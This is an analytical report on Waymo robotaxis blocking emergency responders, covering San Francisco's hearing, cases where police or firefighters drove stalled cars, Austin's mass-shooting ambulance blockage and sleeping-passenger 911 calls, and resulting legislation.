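### Waymo's answer

Michael Magee, Waymo's government relations director for California, began by saying that the company's cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers do. This is relevant to first responders' workload, though it does not answer a complaint about blocked streets. A serious crash can occupy police officers, firefighters and an ambulance crew for far longer than a stuck car does. If Waymo's figure is right, the city should weigh the hours saved by fewer crashes against the hours its staff spend on stalled cars, though that saving would not help a patient whose ambulance is delayed.

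Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, repeated the company's explanation of the backlog. Jain said that after the software changes, cars at dark signals in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

Mahmood was more concerned about the people answering the requests, and asked how the company could justify relying on workers in the Philippines to assess conditions in San Francisco during an emergency. Jain replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage, and that Waymo had "dynamic systems" for adding staff when demand rose. Jain is probably right about location, because the cars were waiting for a free worker and would have waited just as long for one in Arizona. The claim about staffing is harder to accept, because any such system Waymo had in December did not add enough people in time.

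Sam Cooper, Waymo's incident response manager, gave the fullest apology. Cooper said the company "takes full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening" and called its delay in contacting the city "unacceptable". Waymo's representatives also apologized for the disruption in general, but Cooper accepted responsibility only for the failure to communicate, which is easier to fix than the shortage of people to move cars.

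Waymo's representatives also described the changes since December, including the software update, the extra training for emergency line staff and the system for ranking problems. Cooper said the company had improved its ability to add staff during large incidents.

### The argument over training

Mahmood asked what Waymo was doing to make sure first responders could spend a crisis helping people. Cooper pointed to the company's online program, which had helped train 1,000 first responders in San Francisco.

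This annoyed Mahmood. "You kind of still expect our first responders to do roadside assistance," he said, and Waymo was only offering to train them to do it better. He had not heard how the company would do some of the work itself. Wong added that "our first responders should not be AAA roadside assistance". AAA is an American motoring club whose members pay for help when their cars break down, whereas San Francisco's taxpayers were paying for the help Waymo got.

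Mahmood had good reason to be dissatisfied, because training makes each manual retrieval faster but does not reduce the number the city has to do. It could increase that number, since an officer who can move a Waymo in two minutes has less reason to wait ten minutes for a roadside crew. Waymo would then have less need to hire roadside crews. Officers also spend city working hours on the training.

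Still, the city needs some of its staff to have this training, because the takeover feature is of little use to crews who don't know how it works. In Austin the day before, a police officer who knew the procedure had moved the Waymo sooner than any roadside crew was likely to arrive. Waymo told SFGATE that it had built the feature because first responders asked for it. The company added that it did "not seek to make it the default" and wanted to limit its use as far as possible.

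Waymo and Mahmood therefore agreed that responders should move the cars only as a last resort. But Mahmood had asked what Waymo would do so that responders seldom had to move them, and training prepares responders for the times when they do have to.

### What Waymo would not say

Waymo's representatives gave few firm commitments. The questions they left open, as SFCTA and KQED reported them, were mostly about numbers.

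| Question | Waymo's answer |
| --- | --- |
| How long did disabled cars obstruct traffic? | Declined to disclose |
| What is the ratio of remote workers to the whole fleet? | Declined to disclose, although it gave approximate totals for both |
| How many staff has Waymo added to handle surges? | Cooper could not give a number at the time |
| When will Waymo have more capacity? | Declined to disclose |
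| Will Waymo connect the city's "avoid the area" notices to its software? | No commitment, but willing to discuss it after the hearing |

The number of extra staff Waymo can call on matters most for the next disaster. Mahmood said in closing that the company needed to expand its staffing and be able to bring in a much larger workforce in an emergency. Without that number, the supervisors could not judge whether Waymo had done so.

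Both the fire department and Carroll's department had recommended the software connection, so that a notice would keep Waymos out of an emergency scene. Cooper refused to commit to it, and as an incident response manager may not have had the authority to promise new software. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, was about to require companies to act on emergency geofencing messages, but a company can comply with a message without connecting the city's system to its own.

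AB 1777 also required companies to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds, starting July 1, 2026. Mahmood called the gap between that standard and "the 50 minutes that we heard about today" massive. The 50-minute delay was the worst among the dispatchers' 31 calls. The usual delay was much shorter, though many of the other calls may also have missed the 30-second standard.

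### The unions

Before the hearing, unions rallied outside City Hall. They included Teamsters Joint Council 7, which represents freight and delivery workers; SEIU Local 1021, whose members include city employees; the California Gig Workers Union, which speaks for Uber and Lyft drivers; and the firefighters' Local 798. They all objected to Waymos blocking emergency vehicles, but most also had their members' jobs to protect.

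The firefighters' interest was closest to the subject of the hearing. Gebler asked to be part of the conversation and said that "we can't have roads being blocked". Quentin Booker, a sanitation driver, similarly complained that driverless cars delay garbage and recycling collection, according to a Teamsters press release (2026). Waymo would settle both complaints if it always moved its cars promptly.

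It would do little for the Uber and Lyft drivers. One of them told KTVU that she now had to work 12 hours a day to make ends meet, and blamed driverless cars for falling fares. Waymos that never got stuck would compete with her more effectively. Josie Mooney, Local 1021's executive director, told the committee that the livelihoods of 800,000 drivers depended on its solidarity. The drivers had recently won the right to organize in California, so the unions presumably also stood to lose future members.

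The supervisors tried to limit public comment to the blackout and emergency response, but The Voice of San Francisco reported that it was almost exclusively about jobs. KQED's account included more about safety. Kristin Hardy, a regional vice president of Local 1021, read a statement by her daughter, whose dog had died after a Waymo hit him. At the rally, Theresa Rutherford, the local's president, spoke about the "golden hour", the first 60 minutes, when medical treatment can do most to save a life.

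SEIU Local 1021 wanted Waymos off the streets until there were guarantees on safety, transparency, emergency coordination and jobs, according to its *Uber and Lyft drivers join freight, delivery*. This went well beyond anything Carroll or Rabbitt is reported to have asked for. The unions' interest in jobs is a reason to treat their broader safety claims with caution, but it doesn't weaken the case about first responders, which rests mainly on the city's dispatch records and Waymo's figures. CPUC's *Reporters' Transcript* (2026) shows that in June, Local 1021 and other SEIU branches were pursuing a formal complaint against Waymo at the state level.

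### What the committee could do, and what the supervisors did next

The committee voted 3–0 to mark the hearing "heard and filed", which closed the matter without an order. It had little choice because the city had, as SFCTA (2026) put it in a February presentation, "No local permitting authority over AVs". The Teamsters wrote that Waymo had been "compelled to testify", but the agenda had only requested a report.

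The supervisors could still ask for cooperation, and they urged Waymo and the city's departments to work with SFCTA and its counterpart across the bay in Contra Costa County on communication protocols and plans for major emergencies. A federal street safety grant would fund the work. Another supervisor, Jackie Fielder, had called for more local control over driverless cars but had not introduced a resolution by the hearing.

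The supervisors returned to the subject after Waymos added to the gridlock following the July 4 fireworks. Mahmood sent a letter of inquiry to the mayor's office and three city departments, asking how they had coordinated that night and how the event had affected emergency responders. He said the letter was "not about assigning blame", according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Supervisor Connie Chan asked the city attorney to draft a cost recovery law that would charge companies a fee when one of their cars caused a false emergency report or impeded an emergency response. The fee is meant to repay the city for its expenses rather than to punish companies, although ABC7's headline called it a fine. Chan's office hoped the law would take effect before the end of 2026. She was still working on the draft on July 28, according to The Voice of San Francisco's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi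 federal bill following Waymo incidents* (2026).

That same day, the supervisors also voted on the question as the commissioners who run SFCTA. SFCTA's *Resolution No. 27-01* (2026) records a 9–0 vote to support state bill SB 1246, with Mahmood and Wong in favor and Chan among the two absent. The bill would make companies send a local incident technician, a person who comes to the scene on the manufacturer's behalf. It would also let city attorneys sue companies that break the rules. State agencies could get the companies' emergency response data on request under the bill, and the only change the supervisors wanted was for that data to be published every quarter.

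Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on September 30. Starting in July 2028, companies must send a technician when emergency officials request one and must report to the state every quarter, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

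## The Redwood City fire and other cases where responders drove the car

During the blackout, first responders spent far more time on hold and working around stopped Waymos than driving them. But six months before the supervisors' hearing, a California Highway Patrol officer drove a Waymo off a freeway closed by a grass fire, after a Waymo worker called 911 for help.

### A Waymo on a closed freeway

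Just before 5 PM on August 30, 2025, a car caught fire on Interstate 280 in Woodside, near Redwood City, south of San Francisco. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported that the flames spread up a hillside and jumped the highway, which closed in both directions. Officers directed traffic off at two exits and escorted stranded southbound drivers back up the freeway the wrong way.

One of the stranded cars was a Waymo with one passenger in the back seat. At first it tried to keep going south. Isaiah Narciso, a driver who filmed it while stuck in the same traffic, said it pulled onto the shoulder and then had to back up because officers had told the cars ahead to turn around and return that way.

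Waymo's remote assistance team could not get the car out, and a company worker called 911. According to Briefly's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*, a summary of an investigation by the technology news site TechCrunch, the worker said the highway patrol had turned everyone around but "unfortunately our car is not able to turn around". The worker wanted officers at the scene to drive the car away and arrange transport for the passenger.

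An officer phoned Waymo, whose staff authorized a manual takeover. The officer drove the car the wrong way off the freeway and left it in a park-and-ride lot at Edgewood Road. Moving it took him about 30 minutes, according to The Machine Herald's *Waymo Robotaxis Force First Responders Into Roadside Assistance Role* (2026), an AI-written article that also draws on TechCrunch. Waymo later had a private tow truck collect the car.

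Calling 911 was reasonable, since a passenger was in a car that could not leave the area of a fire. The request for transport is harder to justify, because once the car had reached the lot, Waymo could presumably have paid for a cab.

### Why Waymo's own staff did not move it

The 911 call shows that Waymo's staff understood what the officers wanted, but remote workers can only propose a path, and the software decides whether to take it. The car most likely stayed put because its software won't drive against traffic on a freeway. That is normally a good rule, but a human driver knows that a police officer can suspend it. The tool that lets Waymo's staff move a car forward at 2 miles an hour would not have helped, even if it existed then, because this car had to turn around and drive back to an exit.

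It is less clear why a roadside crew did not come. Waymo promises riders that a crew will reach them within a few minutes, but no account of the fire mentions one. Officers had stopped northbound traffic at Woodside Road and southbound traffic at Edgewood Road, according to CBS News' *Edgewood Fire in Woodside shut down Interstate 280, several homes evacuated*. A crew would have needed permission to pass a roadblock and then drive toward the fire, against the traffic coming out. Waymo also told The Almanac that it did not run its ride service in that area, so the nearest crew may have been some distance away. It did not say whether the passenger was an employee.

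The officer could have taken the passenger out and left the Waymo where it was until the freeway reopened, which happened by 10:15 PM. But drivers were using the shoulder to get away, and a Waymo stopped there could have blocked them. His decision to drive the car is one of the easiest to understand among the known cases.

The officer stepped in because the Waymo had no driver to follow the order to turn around, which every other driver in the line could apparently do. An officer would also have helped a driver whose engine had died near the fire, but the Waymo had not broken down. A repeat on a California freeway is unlikely while the DMV's ban of November 2026 lasts, but a fire on an ordinary two-lane road could cause the same problem.

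### TechCrunch's six cases

TechCrunch published its investigation on March 25, 2026, three weeks after the San Francisco hearing. Its reporters used public records, body camera footage and interviews, according to The Machine Herald. They found at least six instances in which first responders had to take control of Waymos and move them out of traffic during emergencies, as Briefly summarizes the finding. The published summaries name these places:

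| Place | Date | Why the car was in the way | What responders did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interstate 280 near Redwood City | August 30, 2025 | It could not turn around at a fire | Drove it to a park-and-ride lot |
| San Francisco | December 20, 2025 | Waymos stopped during the blackout | Moved two cars by Waymo's count, at least four by the city's |
| Atlanta | February 17, 2026 | It entered a police standoff | Switched off automated driving |
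| Austin | March 1, 2026 | It blocked an ambulance going to a mass shooting | Drove it into a garage |
| Nashville | Late March 2026 | It stalled in an intersection | Drove it away |

TechCrunch may have reached its total of six by adding the four single-car cases to the two blackout takeovers that Waymo acknowledged, but neither summary gives a full list. The Machine Herald also needs checking against better sources, because it reports the number of stops in the blackout as the number of cars and dates the Austin shooting a day late.

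The March case in Nashville has the weakest support. The only other source for it is OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Malfunctions Cause Traffic Disruptions and Emergency Response Interventions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, which mentions blocked intersections in the city but gives no details.

In Atlanta, the officer may not have driven the car. A Waymo carrying a passenger drove past several marked police vehicles and stopped in the middle of the crime scene, according to Rallies' *Waymo Robotaxi Stalls in Police Standoff After Recall of 2,000 Vehicles*, an item on an investment news site. An officer disengaged the automated system, and a roadside crew then retrieved the car. If TechCrunch counted this case, its six are cases in which responders took control of the car but did not necessarily drive it.

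In Atlanta, police made the car safe and Waymo's people took it away, which is fairly close to the division of work San Francisco's officials wanted. Dealing with the car still took an officer's attention during a standoff. The city's police already had a six-page procedure for pulling over, disabling or moving a Waymo, according to Axios Atlanta, which placed the February incident on Cheshire Bridge Road.

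TechCrunch wrote that the Redwood City fire "could be viewed as an edge case" but presented it as part of a pattern. Waymo's response, according to The Machine Herald, was that it had trained more than 30,000 first responders to deal with its cars. The same answer had annoyed Mahmood at the hearing. It does not explain why Waymo's own crews were absent, and training does not always reach the person who needs it. The fire district in Woodside had trained jointly with Waymo, its chief told The Almanac, but the person who had to drive the car worked for the highway patrol. Waymo had told SFGATE after the hearing that it did not want takeovers to become the default.

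### The Chinatown party and other takeovers

On January 8, 2025, San Francisco police moved two stalled Waymos at a Chinatown night market celebrating Mayor Lurie's inauguration. Mission Local (2025), a neighborhood news site, had a reporter there.

The first car got stuck at about 6:40 PM at Sacramento Street and Grant Avenue, the corner where another Waymo later held up a fire unit during the blackout. Two black limousines, possibly from the mayor's motorcade, had double-parked on Sacramento Street. The Waymo stopped behind them and blocked a bus, which had to let passengers on and off in the intersection, about 100 feet from the stop. Police arrived within a couple of minutes. After the limousines pulled over, someone who appeared to be an officer drove the Waymo away, and the crowd applauded.

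Just after 7 PM, a second Waymo stalled a few blocks up Grant Avenue, at Washington Street. An officer got into the driver's seat and looked over the dashboard while colleagues asked, "Are you able to drive?" and "Are you sure?" He then drove it away.

The limousines had already moved, so the first Waymo might soon have continued by itself, as most of the stopped cars did in the blackout. The officers could not know that, and a busload of people was waiting.

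These two takeovers are probably not among TechCrunch's six. The summaries do not mention them, and a crowded street party is not an emergency. Other cases also fall outside the list:

- On June 7, 2023, a stalled Waymo blocked a fire engine in San Francisco's North Beach. The fire department's report said it took more than eight minutes to get the car into manual mode, according to SFist (2025), a local news site.
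- In 2024, a Waymo failed to complete a U-turn on California Street and stopped Vice President Kamala Harris's motorcade. Police on patrol drove it away, as Bender, in *Waymo self-driving car interrupts Harris’ motorcade in San Francisco*, reported.
- On April 10, 2026, after TechCrunch's article, police in downtown Nashville found a Waymo stopped in a crosswalk. An officer got in once a window was down, proved his identity to Waymo's staff and drove the car off, according to *Watch Tenn. Police Officer Move Self‑Driving Waymo Vehicle Blocking Traffic*.

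With these and the Chinatown cars added to the table, the total is at least 11. That count includes Atlanta and uses Waymo's lower number for the blackout.

It took eight minutes to get one car into manual mode in 2023, far longer than the minute and a half that the whole job took in Austin. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas group that campaigns for safer transportation, defended the arrangement, telling The Texas Tribune (2026) that officers were able to take the wheel and clear the road themselves, which they could not have done four years earlier. SFist also called the Chinatown takeovers an improvement on the days when responders could only look on, though it thought that needing Waymo's permission was unnecessary when lives were at risk. Both are right that it is better for officers to be able to drive a stuck car, but that does not settle how often they should have to.

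### What the count can show

Six is a minimum, because reporters can request records only of events they have a reason to look for, and a firefighter who moves a Waymo in two minutes on the way to a call may never write it up. Even local journalists miss cases. When SFist covered the Chinatown party, it looked for earlier takeovers and found only the one from 2023, although police had driven a Waymo away from the Harris motorcade the year before.

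The six takeovers that reporters found don't give a reliable rate, because they may have missed others. Waymo was giving about 250,000 paid rides a week around the time of the fire and about 400,000 by the following February. At an average of 325,000, it gave nearly ten million rides in the 30 weeks between the fire and TechCrunch's article. Six takeovers would be one for every 1.6 million rides. If reporters found only one case in ten, the rate would be one in 160,000, or two or three a week at February's ride volume. Nobody outside Waymo can say which estimate is closer. Even for the day of the blackout, the best-documented of all, Waymo's and San Francisco's figures differed by a factor of two.

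The cases come from four states and involve a fire, a police standoff, a power cut and ordinary intersections, so the problem is not confined to one city or one cause. Waymo's software fix for dark traffic signals would have helped only with the power cut.

Waymo should have a complete count of takeovers, because its staff authorize each one. Cities mostly count a broader range of incidents. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) reports that Austin had received complaints about 172 incidents with Waymos since July 2024, but a complaint can be about any kind of trouble with a car. In August 2023, San Francisco presented about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars that its fire department had logged that year, including near misses with firefighters and cars that blocked a station entrance, according to City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety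 and First Responders* (2023). A later CNN investigation found disruptions to emergency response as well as close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, according to Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*.

### Do responders "have to" drive the cars?

Two days after TechCrunch's article, the transportation news site Streetsblog ran a one-sentence item on it in a daily list of headlines, *Friday’s Headlines Take a Free Ride* (Aued, 2026). The summary above the list put the finding more strongly, saying that "when a robotaxi gets stuck, emergency responders have to get behind the wheel." Aued credited TechCrunch and added no reporting, so the item is not independent evidence. He also wrote that Waymo "often" relies on responders as backup drivers, but a count of at least six cases cannot establish that.

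The summary is wrong as a general statement because it doesn't fit the blackout, the only event with figures for who moved the cars. About 96% of the long stops ended without anyone coming to move the car. By Waymo's count, roadside crews and tow trucks handled 62 of the rest and first responders handled two, or about 3%. The city says first responders handled at least four, which would raise their share to about 6%.

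Those percentages probably understate responders' share of the urgent work. Waymo's total includes parked cars that weren't blocking anyone. The blackout was also unusual because the police were busy with other work. On a normal evening, an officer may well be the closest person who can move the car.

The phrase "have to" fits the fire on Interstate 280, where other drivers needed the shoulder and Waymo's crew would have had to get past a roadblock. It fits Chinatown less well, because the officers there could probably have waited for Waymo's crew, though that would have kept the bus and its passengers waiting.

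## Austin: a blocked ambulance and sleeping passengers

The Austin takeover is the best documented one that TechCrunch found, because a bystander filmed it during a mass shooting. Early on March 1, 2026, a gunman opened fire at Buford's, a bar on West Sixth Street in the city's nightlife district. He killed three people and wounded 15 before police shot him dead. About a block and a half away, a Waymo stopped across the road, blocking an ambulance.

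Austin has also counted how often its crews go out to passengers who have fallen asleep in the cars, a number that most cities with robotaxis are reluctant to discuss. Those calls have caused much less anger than the blocked ambulance, but they probably take up far more of the crews' time.

### The ambulance on Nueces Street

The first 911 call came at 1:58 AM, according to The Austin Chronicle. An early report, FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, put it at about 1:40. The Chronicle's time is probably more accurate, because it is more exact and was published after city officials had reviewed the response. Police Chief Lisa Davis later told council members that police officers and paramedics arrived within 57 seconds.

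A rider had hailed the Waymo for a pickup near the shooting. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that as the car approached, it "identified a road blockage and began executing a U-turn", then "briefly yielded" partway through the turn when an ambulance appeared. Roger Patterson, a commander at Austin-Travis County Emergency Medical Services (EMS), said this happened about eight minutes later. That would be shortly after 2 AM if he was counting from the first call.

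The car stopped for the ambulance, which is normally right, but it did so while sideways across the street. A human driver would probably have finished the turn or pulled forward to the curb. Waymo gave a slightly different account in CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, saying the car immediately began the U-turn to clear the way. In either case, the turn was reasonable, and stopping halfway through it caused the problem.

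The bystander's video runs for nearly two minutes. Axios used it to time the officer's actions:

| Time in the video | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Start | The Waymo is already standing across the street with the ambulance behind it |
| About 30 seconds | A police officer arrives and scans the QR code on the car to contact Waymo |
| About 1 minute | He gets access to the car and climbs into the front seat |
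| Just under 2 minutes | He has switched off the automated driving and driven into a parking garage |

Axios' earlier report, *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, describes the officer talking to the company through the car's speaker system. He may have scanned the code first and then spoken through the car.

Accounts of the delay range from one minute to "a few". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the Waymo blocked the street for about a minute as the ambulance tried to pass. The Texas Tribune reported that the officer moved it within two minutes of arriving. Five council members wrote to Waymo that moving it took about two minutes, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. Waymo said the entire episode lasted under three minutes. Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026) reported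 that police officials told the council members in April that it took a few minutes.

Most of these figures are compatible because they measure from different starting points. The Tribune counted from the officer's arrival. Waymo presumably counted from when the car stopped, before the filming began. The one-minute figure is too short for the whole blockage, since the video alone shows nearly two minutes, but it may be about right for how long the ambulance waited.

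The ambulance in the video did not wait for the officer to finish. Patterson said it took another route, so the takeover cleared the street only for other vehicles. The ambulance lost the time it spent waiting plus the extra driving time, and officials gave no figure for the detour.

### Did the delay hurt anyone?

Robert Luckritz, the chief of the emergency service, said at a press conference the next day that the service did not believe the blocked ambulance had "any impact on patient outcomes". More than 20 of the service's units and other resources had responded, the first within a minute. The service's spokesperson, Captain Christa Stedman, said the episode ended quickly "without a significant impact to patient care". City officials still held that view in late April, after the departments had reviewed the response.

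There is no good reason to doubt this finding. The service had little to gain from protecting Waymo, and its explanation is plausible, because paramedics were already treating people when the ambulance on Nueces Street had to turn around. But that explanation doesn't apply to every emergency. A mass shooting brings many ambulances, so losing one for a few minutes may not matter. Someone who collapses at home usually gets one or two, and a Waymo blocking the road could delay the only help on its way. In San Francisco's blackout, an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo stopped it.

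Officials' reassurance also concerned the blockage on Nueces Street, which was not the only one that night.

### More Waymos at Sixth and Guadalupe

Minutes after the first blockage, firefighters set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh Streets. They then found four or five Waymos lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them, according to The Austin Chronicle. Firefighters and police officers signaled the cars by hand to continue south. Matthew Holmes, a fire department battalion chief, said they tried for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

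This second blockage was arguably worse. It involved more Waymos and more ambulances, lasted at least several minutes, and occupied staff from two departments. It got less attention, probably because the video that spread online showed the other car.

Lieutenant William White of the Austin police said that driverless cars had struggled with people directing traffic since July 2023, and were "complying more with traffic signals" than with officers. That can't fully explain why the cars at Guadalupe did not go, because the light must have turned green during those cycles. Crowds may have been part of the reason. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles* reported that another video from that night showed a Waymo frozen because of the foot traffic around it.

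### The exclusion zone that came late

Austin has a system that is meant to keep robotaxis away from such scenes. When a serious emergency begins, the city's dispatch software automatically emails the companies an emergency geofencing message. Seven months before the shooting, Bray (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Update*, told the city's Urban Transportation Commission that the city expects the companies to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet away for an hour. The city cannot require this, because Texas law bars cities from regulating the cars.

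On March 1 the zone was late and too small. Paige Ellis, who chairs the city council's Mobility Committee, said the zone took effect about half an hour after the dispatchers' notice, according to FOX 7 Austin's follow-up report, also titled *Austin 6th Street shooting*. Patterson said the zone was "significantly smaller" than 1,000 feet.

Waymo said it set up its initial avoidance zones as soon as it learned of the incident from the city, and enlarged them as the city's information made the scale clearer. Both accounts could be true if Waymo drew a small zone early and Ellis was timing the full one. They could also differ over when the company "learned" of the shooting, since an automatic email may sit unread at 2 AM. Knowing when Waymo received the email and when it drew each zone would resolve this.

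The zone matters more than anything the officer did at the car. A block and a half is almost certainly less than 1,000 feet, so a full zone would have covered the place where the Waymo stopped. If Waymo had set up the zone within five minutes of the first call, the car probably would not have driven toward the bar, and the rider would have had to walk a few blocks. If Waymo took half an hour after an early notice, the zone took effect about 20 minutes after the car had blocked the ambulance.

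### The officer's minute and a half

Stedman said the officer had "followed established protocol", but the officer still needed about 90 seconds to take over the car, because someone has to stand at the car, speak to Waymo's staff, get in and drive.

The officer's 90 seconds mattered more at a shooting than they would have on a normal night, because he could have used them to help the wounded, control the crowd or direct ambulances. Given how quickly police arrived, they had probably already killed the gunman. But they could not be sure the danger was over, and they later called in an explosives team to check the gunman's vehicle. The five council members wrote that it was "unacceptable" for emergency personnel to have to divert their attention to a robotaxi during an active response.

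A roadside crew was unlikely to come as fast, so to spare the officer the job, Waymo would have had to keep the car away or get it to finish its turn within seconds.

### The April meeting and Waymo's empty chair

On March 11, the council members invited Waymo to discuss the incident in public. The council's Public Safety and Mobility committees held the meeting jointly on April 29. The official agenda, City of Austin's *April 29, 2026 Public Safety Committee Special Called Meeting* (2026), lists briefings by the police, fire and ambulance chiefs, and a separate briefing on earlier incidents with driverless cars.

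Much of the testimony was about driverless cars not responding to people, which officers directing traffic had seen several times. Holmes described a fire in October 2025 at which a Waymo drove into the scene, backed over a hose line and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurized water. Officials also complained that the cars drove through flooded roads and train barricades.

The city's dashboard had logged 248 incidents involving driverless cars from all companies since 2023, up from 230 in early March. Residents and city departments submit the reports, and nobody independently verifies them. Axios reported that the city classed 33.7% of the 172 Waymo incidents between July 2024 and early March 2026 as safety issues, or about 58. The figures show that the incident at the shooting was not isolated, but they are too rough to show whether the cars are getting better or worse per mile.

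Waymo did not attend, and council member Zo Qadri, who represents the district where the shooting took place and had signed the invitation, told his colleagues that the company had declined the previous Friday (Qadri, 2026, *April 29 Special Called Joint Committee Meeting on Autonomous Vehicles*). Waymo said it had "already had the substantive conversations this moment calls for" with all five council offices that signed, more than 15 city officials and the state government. It said it had answered all their questions and given them a confidential account of the event. Shweta Shrivastava, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Axios that a public forum was "probably not the most effective way to really get into the details".

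She may be right about the details, since engineers and dispatchers can work out the timing of an email alert better in a private meeting than in front of cameras. But the council members also wanted the public to hear the answers. Krista Laine, one of the five, said private talks were important but the public deserved to hear the discussion, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo declines to meet with Austin leaders*. Waymo gave Austin residents a written statement, whereas eight weeks earlier it had sent people to a hearing in San Francisco, where supervisors could put on record which questions Waymo's representatives would not answer.

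Qadri said before the meeting that Waymo had made no written or verbal commitment to adopt the solutions city staff had proposed. The city could not force Waymo to make one.

### What changed afterward

Waymo made one change that addresses the cause of the trouble. It told FOX 7 Austin that its exclusion zones for significant events now match or exceed the city's request for 1,000 feet and one hour. If the company applies them quickly, this is the most useful fix to come out of the shooting. But Ellis's complaint was about the half hour before the zone existed, and a large zone set up after 30 minutes would not have kept the car off Nueces Street.

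The city has some reason to want proof. Waymo updated its software after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, but the violations continued. The school district wrote that the updates were "not working as intended nor as quickly as required", according to The Austin Chronicle. A missing exclusion zone would be harder to notice than a car passing a school bus, because it shows only when a car gets in the way.

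Holmes said the fire department had offered to stage practice scenes for Waymo, with hose lines, intersections and firefighters giving hand signals, but the company had "yet to take us up on that". Such practice could reduce the number of takeovers, unlike the training that Waymo gives firefighters. Waymo said only that it continually updates its emergency procedures using lessons and feedback from local partners.

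City staff recommended that all the companies create exclusion zones for serious emergencies, share their disaster plans, join citywide emergency planning and meet regularly with the city about improvements. Staff also asked the state for stronger powers, including digital ticketing so that officers could ticket the cars more quickly.

By late September, Austin's first responders had also completed training on Tesla's Cybercab, according to *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* (Leh, 2026). Each new model gives responders more to learn. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, a Phoenix suburb where Waymo operates, wants one standard way to immobilize any robotaxi, open its doors and reach the company's staff. He said firefighters with a four-minute response time can't be expected to look up which company's vehicle they are dealing with.

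### Ninety-nine sleepers

*Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, a Bloomberg article reprinted by TTNews, describes Ditto Kasendar, a Waymo rider in Los Angeles who fell asleep on a six-minute trip home from a friend's birthday party. A remote worker tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers and finally called 911. Nearly an hour after the trip ended, firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right.

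Police and firefighters in Austin call these cases "sleepers". Patterson said the city recorded 99 of them in Waymo's first nine months of service there, or about 11 a month. Only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to the hospital, which would be about three of the 99.

A taxi driver can shake a passenger who won't wake up, but Waymo's remote staff can only talk through the speakers and look through the interior cameras. If the passenger doesn't respond, company protocols often require the staff to call 911.

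If the remote worker can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. They have little choice, because a dying passenger can look drunk on camera, and mistaking one for a drunk could be fatal. So the city sends a full emergency response to someone who is usually just asleep. Patterson told the council members that the calls are "very resource-heavy".

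San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, according to Austin officials, though San Francisco did not give Bloomberg a number. That total is about 21 a month, nearly twice Austin's average. But San Francisco had about 1,000 Waymos at the end of that year, and Austin had a little over 100 in August, so Austin seems to have had several times as many incidents per car. The size of the gap is uncertain because Austin's fleet may have grown considerably over the nine months and the cities may count incidents differently. More late-night trips home from bars in Austin could also explain part of the gap.

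### Comparing the two burdens

Neither Patterson nor Waymo said how long a sleeper call takes. If each one occupies four firefighters and two paramedics for 20 minutes, that is two hours of labor per call, or about 22 hours a month. Both the crew size and the duration are guesses. The officer on Nueces Street spent a minute and a half. Even including the several minutes his colleagues lost at Guadalupe, the delays at the shooting took less labor than a few sleeper calls.

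A blocked ambulance is rare, but it can hurt a patient directly, and it is most likely to happen when police and paramedics are busiest. A call about a sleeping passenger mainly endangers anyone else who needs an ambulance while the nearest one is occupied. On the same guesses, these calls would occupy one crew for under four hours a month, or about 0.5% of the time, so the risk on any given night is small. But it grows with the number of rides, and Waymo is expanding.

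The 911 calls about sleeping passengers are also needless only in hindsight. About three of the 99 passengers went to the hospital, and nobody at a remote center could have identified them in advance. Waymo would be making a mistake if it stopped calling 911, or if it sent a roadside crew first and waited for their report before calling. The crew could wake a sleeping passenger, but a passenger whose heart had stopped would probably be dead by the time the crew arrived.

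It would be better to find out sooner whether the passenger is breathing, because that decides how Austin's dispatchers treat the call. Waymo already has cameras in the cabin, and adding a sensor that detects breathing might let dispatchers send one paramedic instead of a full crew. An alarm much louder than a voice on the speakers might wake some sleeping passengers. Waymo would have to pay for both, whereas the city's crews now do the checking. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Bloomberg that having somebody else there to take responsibility "divests the company of a lot of incentives to do something".

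## San Francisco's July 4 gridlock in 2026

Some of the Waymos stuck in San Francisco on the night of July 4, 2026, had dead batteries and needed a tow. The Waymo that blocked the ambulance in Austin still worked, so a police officer could drive it away.

The city had put on a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge for the country's 250th anniversary. More than 100,000 people came to the northern waterfront, where fog hid most of the show. As the crowd tried to leave, dozens of Waymos got stuck in the traffic, many of them in the Presidio, a park next to the bridge.

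### A jam with many causes

The streets would have jammed even without Waymos. The bridge was closed, and 41,000 more riders than usual overwhelmed the city's transit system, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Half-mile bus lines, crippling gridlock* (2026). KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* reported that a plan for dedicated bus lanes on Chestnut Street fell through and that an emergency blocked the express bus lane on Van Ness Avenue for part of the evening. About 45 minutes before the fireworks, SFMTA told people to find another way there. It apologized two days later (Barmann, 2026, *SFMTA Apologizes as Supervisors Call For Hearing*).

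Waymo's robotaxis made the gridlock worse. Mayor Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that they had struggled with the traffic and pedestrians even before the fireworks began. By the end of the show they were stuck in travel lanes, "ultimately bringing traffic to a standstill", and Muni shuttles were trapped too, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026).

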